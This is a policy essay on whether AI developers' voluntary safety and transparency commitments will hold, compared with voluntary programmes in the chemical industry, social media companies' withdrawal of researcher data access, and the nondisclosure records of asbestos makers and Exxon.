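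Voluntary programmes can turn out to be less effective than they first appeared. One analysis of 33/50, an American programme to reduce toxic chemicals, found that it had cut members' releases by about 28% in three years. A later study of the chemical industry found a benefit only when it included two chemicals that companies had to phase out by law. Coglianese and Nash conclude that voluntary programmes work best when there is a real threat of regulation, and that they can only modestly supplement regulation.

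Adverse selection is less obvious among AI companies. The White House approached the leading developers first, and most of them later scored better than the companies that joined afterward. Moral hazard is the closer parallel, because AI companies write their own safety frameworks and mostly judge their own compliance. The results would also be harder to measure. King and Lenox could compare companies because a law required all of them to report the same kind of emissions, but AI developers choose different tests and often change them between models.

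### The case for applying the record to AI

Google, Meta and Elon Musk's businesses have all restricted outsiders' access to social media or advertising data, and they now develop advanced AI. OpenAI and Anthropic do not have that history, but NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics groups them with Amazon, Meta and Google as companies so large that one must study them to understand what happens online.

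Companies also have growing commercial reasons to withhold information. Reddit gave its data away until AI companies were willing to pay for it. Details of how a company trains its models have similarly become more valuable, and OpenAI cited competition when it stopped publishing them. A developer may now lose more by helping rivals than it gains in goodwill from researchers.

AI companies' promises about their own conduct have so far been less durable than most of the commitments in the table. Ten months after promising a team a fifth of its computing power, OpenAI disbanded the team. It loosened its rule against releasing high-risk models after 16 months. Anthropic's commitment to pause lasted 29 months before the company dropped it, or 13 if the broader exception it added in a footnote counts as the first restriction. These three promises are well known because the companies changed them,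 so they are weak evidence about promises that attracted less attention. But none of the three carried a penalty for changing course, and neither did Responsible Care.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues make a more troubling comparison, with asbestos companies and Exxon. Asbestos companies were among the first to notice that their product damaged lungs, and Exxon's scientists began making accurate forecasts of global warming in the late 1970s. The companies had no profitable way to fix these problems and did not disclose what they knew. AI developers do publish some bad news. OpenAI, for example, admitted that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. But it released the model anyway, so the admission does not show what a company would do with a finding that made its main product impossible to sell.

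### The case against

Safety disclosures help AI companies in ways that free data rarely helped social media platforms. A hospital that wants to use a model for medical advice needs to know how often the model makes dangerous mistakes. The hospital's insurer would want the same information, and an investor would want to know whether the developer faces lawsuits. IBM, which sells mainly to other businesses, has the highest score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index.

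This argument better explains why developers will test their models than why they will publish the results. A large customer or an insurer can ask for the results under a confidentiality agreement, in which case the public does not see them. CrowdTangle also ended despite being useful to customers. When Facebook bought it, the company praised it as a tool that publishers around the world used to find stories and measure their own performance, according to Nieman Lab.

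Several AI developers have also asked for regulation. OpenAI wants California to extend its AI transparency law to models still in training, and Anthropic's chief executive has proposed federal rules that would require outside testing. If legislators agreed, the law would back up practices that are now voluntary. X and Meta, by contrast, have fought disclosure laws in court for years.

The two industries differ less than these requests suggest. OpenAI opposed California's law before asking for a stronger one, and Musk's AI company is suing to overturn the state's rules on training data. A company also risks little by supporting regulation in general until legislators write a bill that would constrain it. A better test is whether developers keep supporting a specific bill after its requirements become expensive.

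The strongest objection to the comparison is that some secrecy about AI protects the public, because details of how a model's safeguards failed could help an attacker. Hardly any of the data that social media companies withdrew posed that risk. AI companies may therefore have good reason to publish less about certain tests as their models become more capable, and counting every such change as a broken commitment would be unfair.

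A company can also use security as an excuse, as others have used privacy. But it can withhold a dangerous detail from the public and still show it to a regulator or to an outside evaluator who has agreed to keep it secret. If it refuses to show them as well, security is a much less convincing reason.
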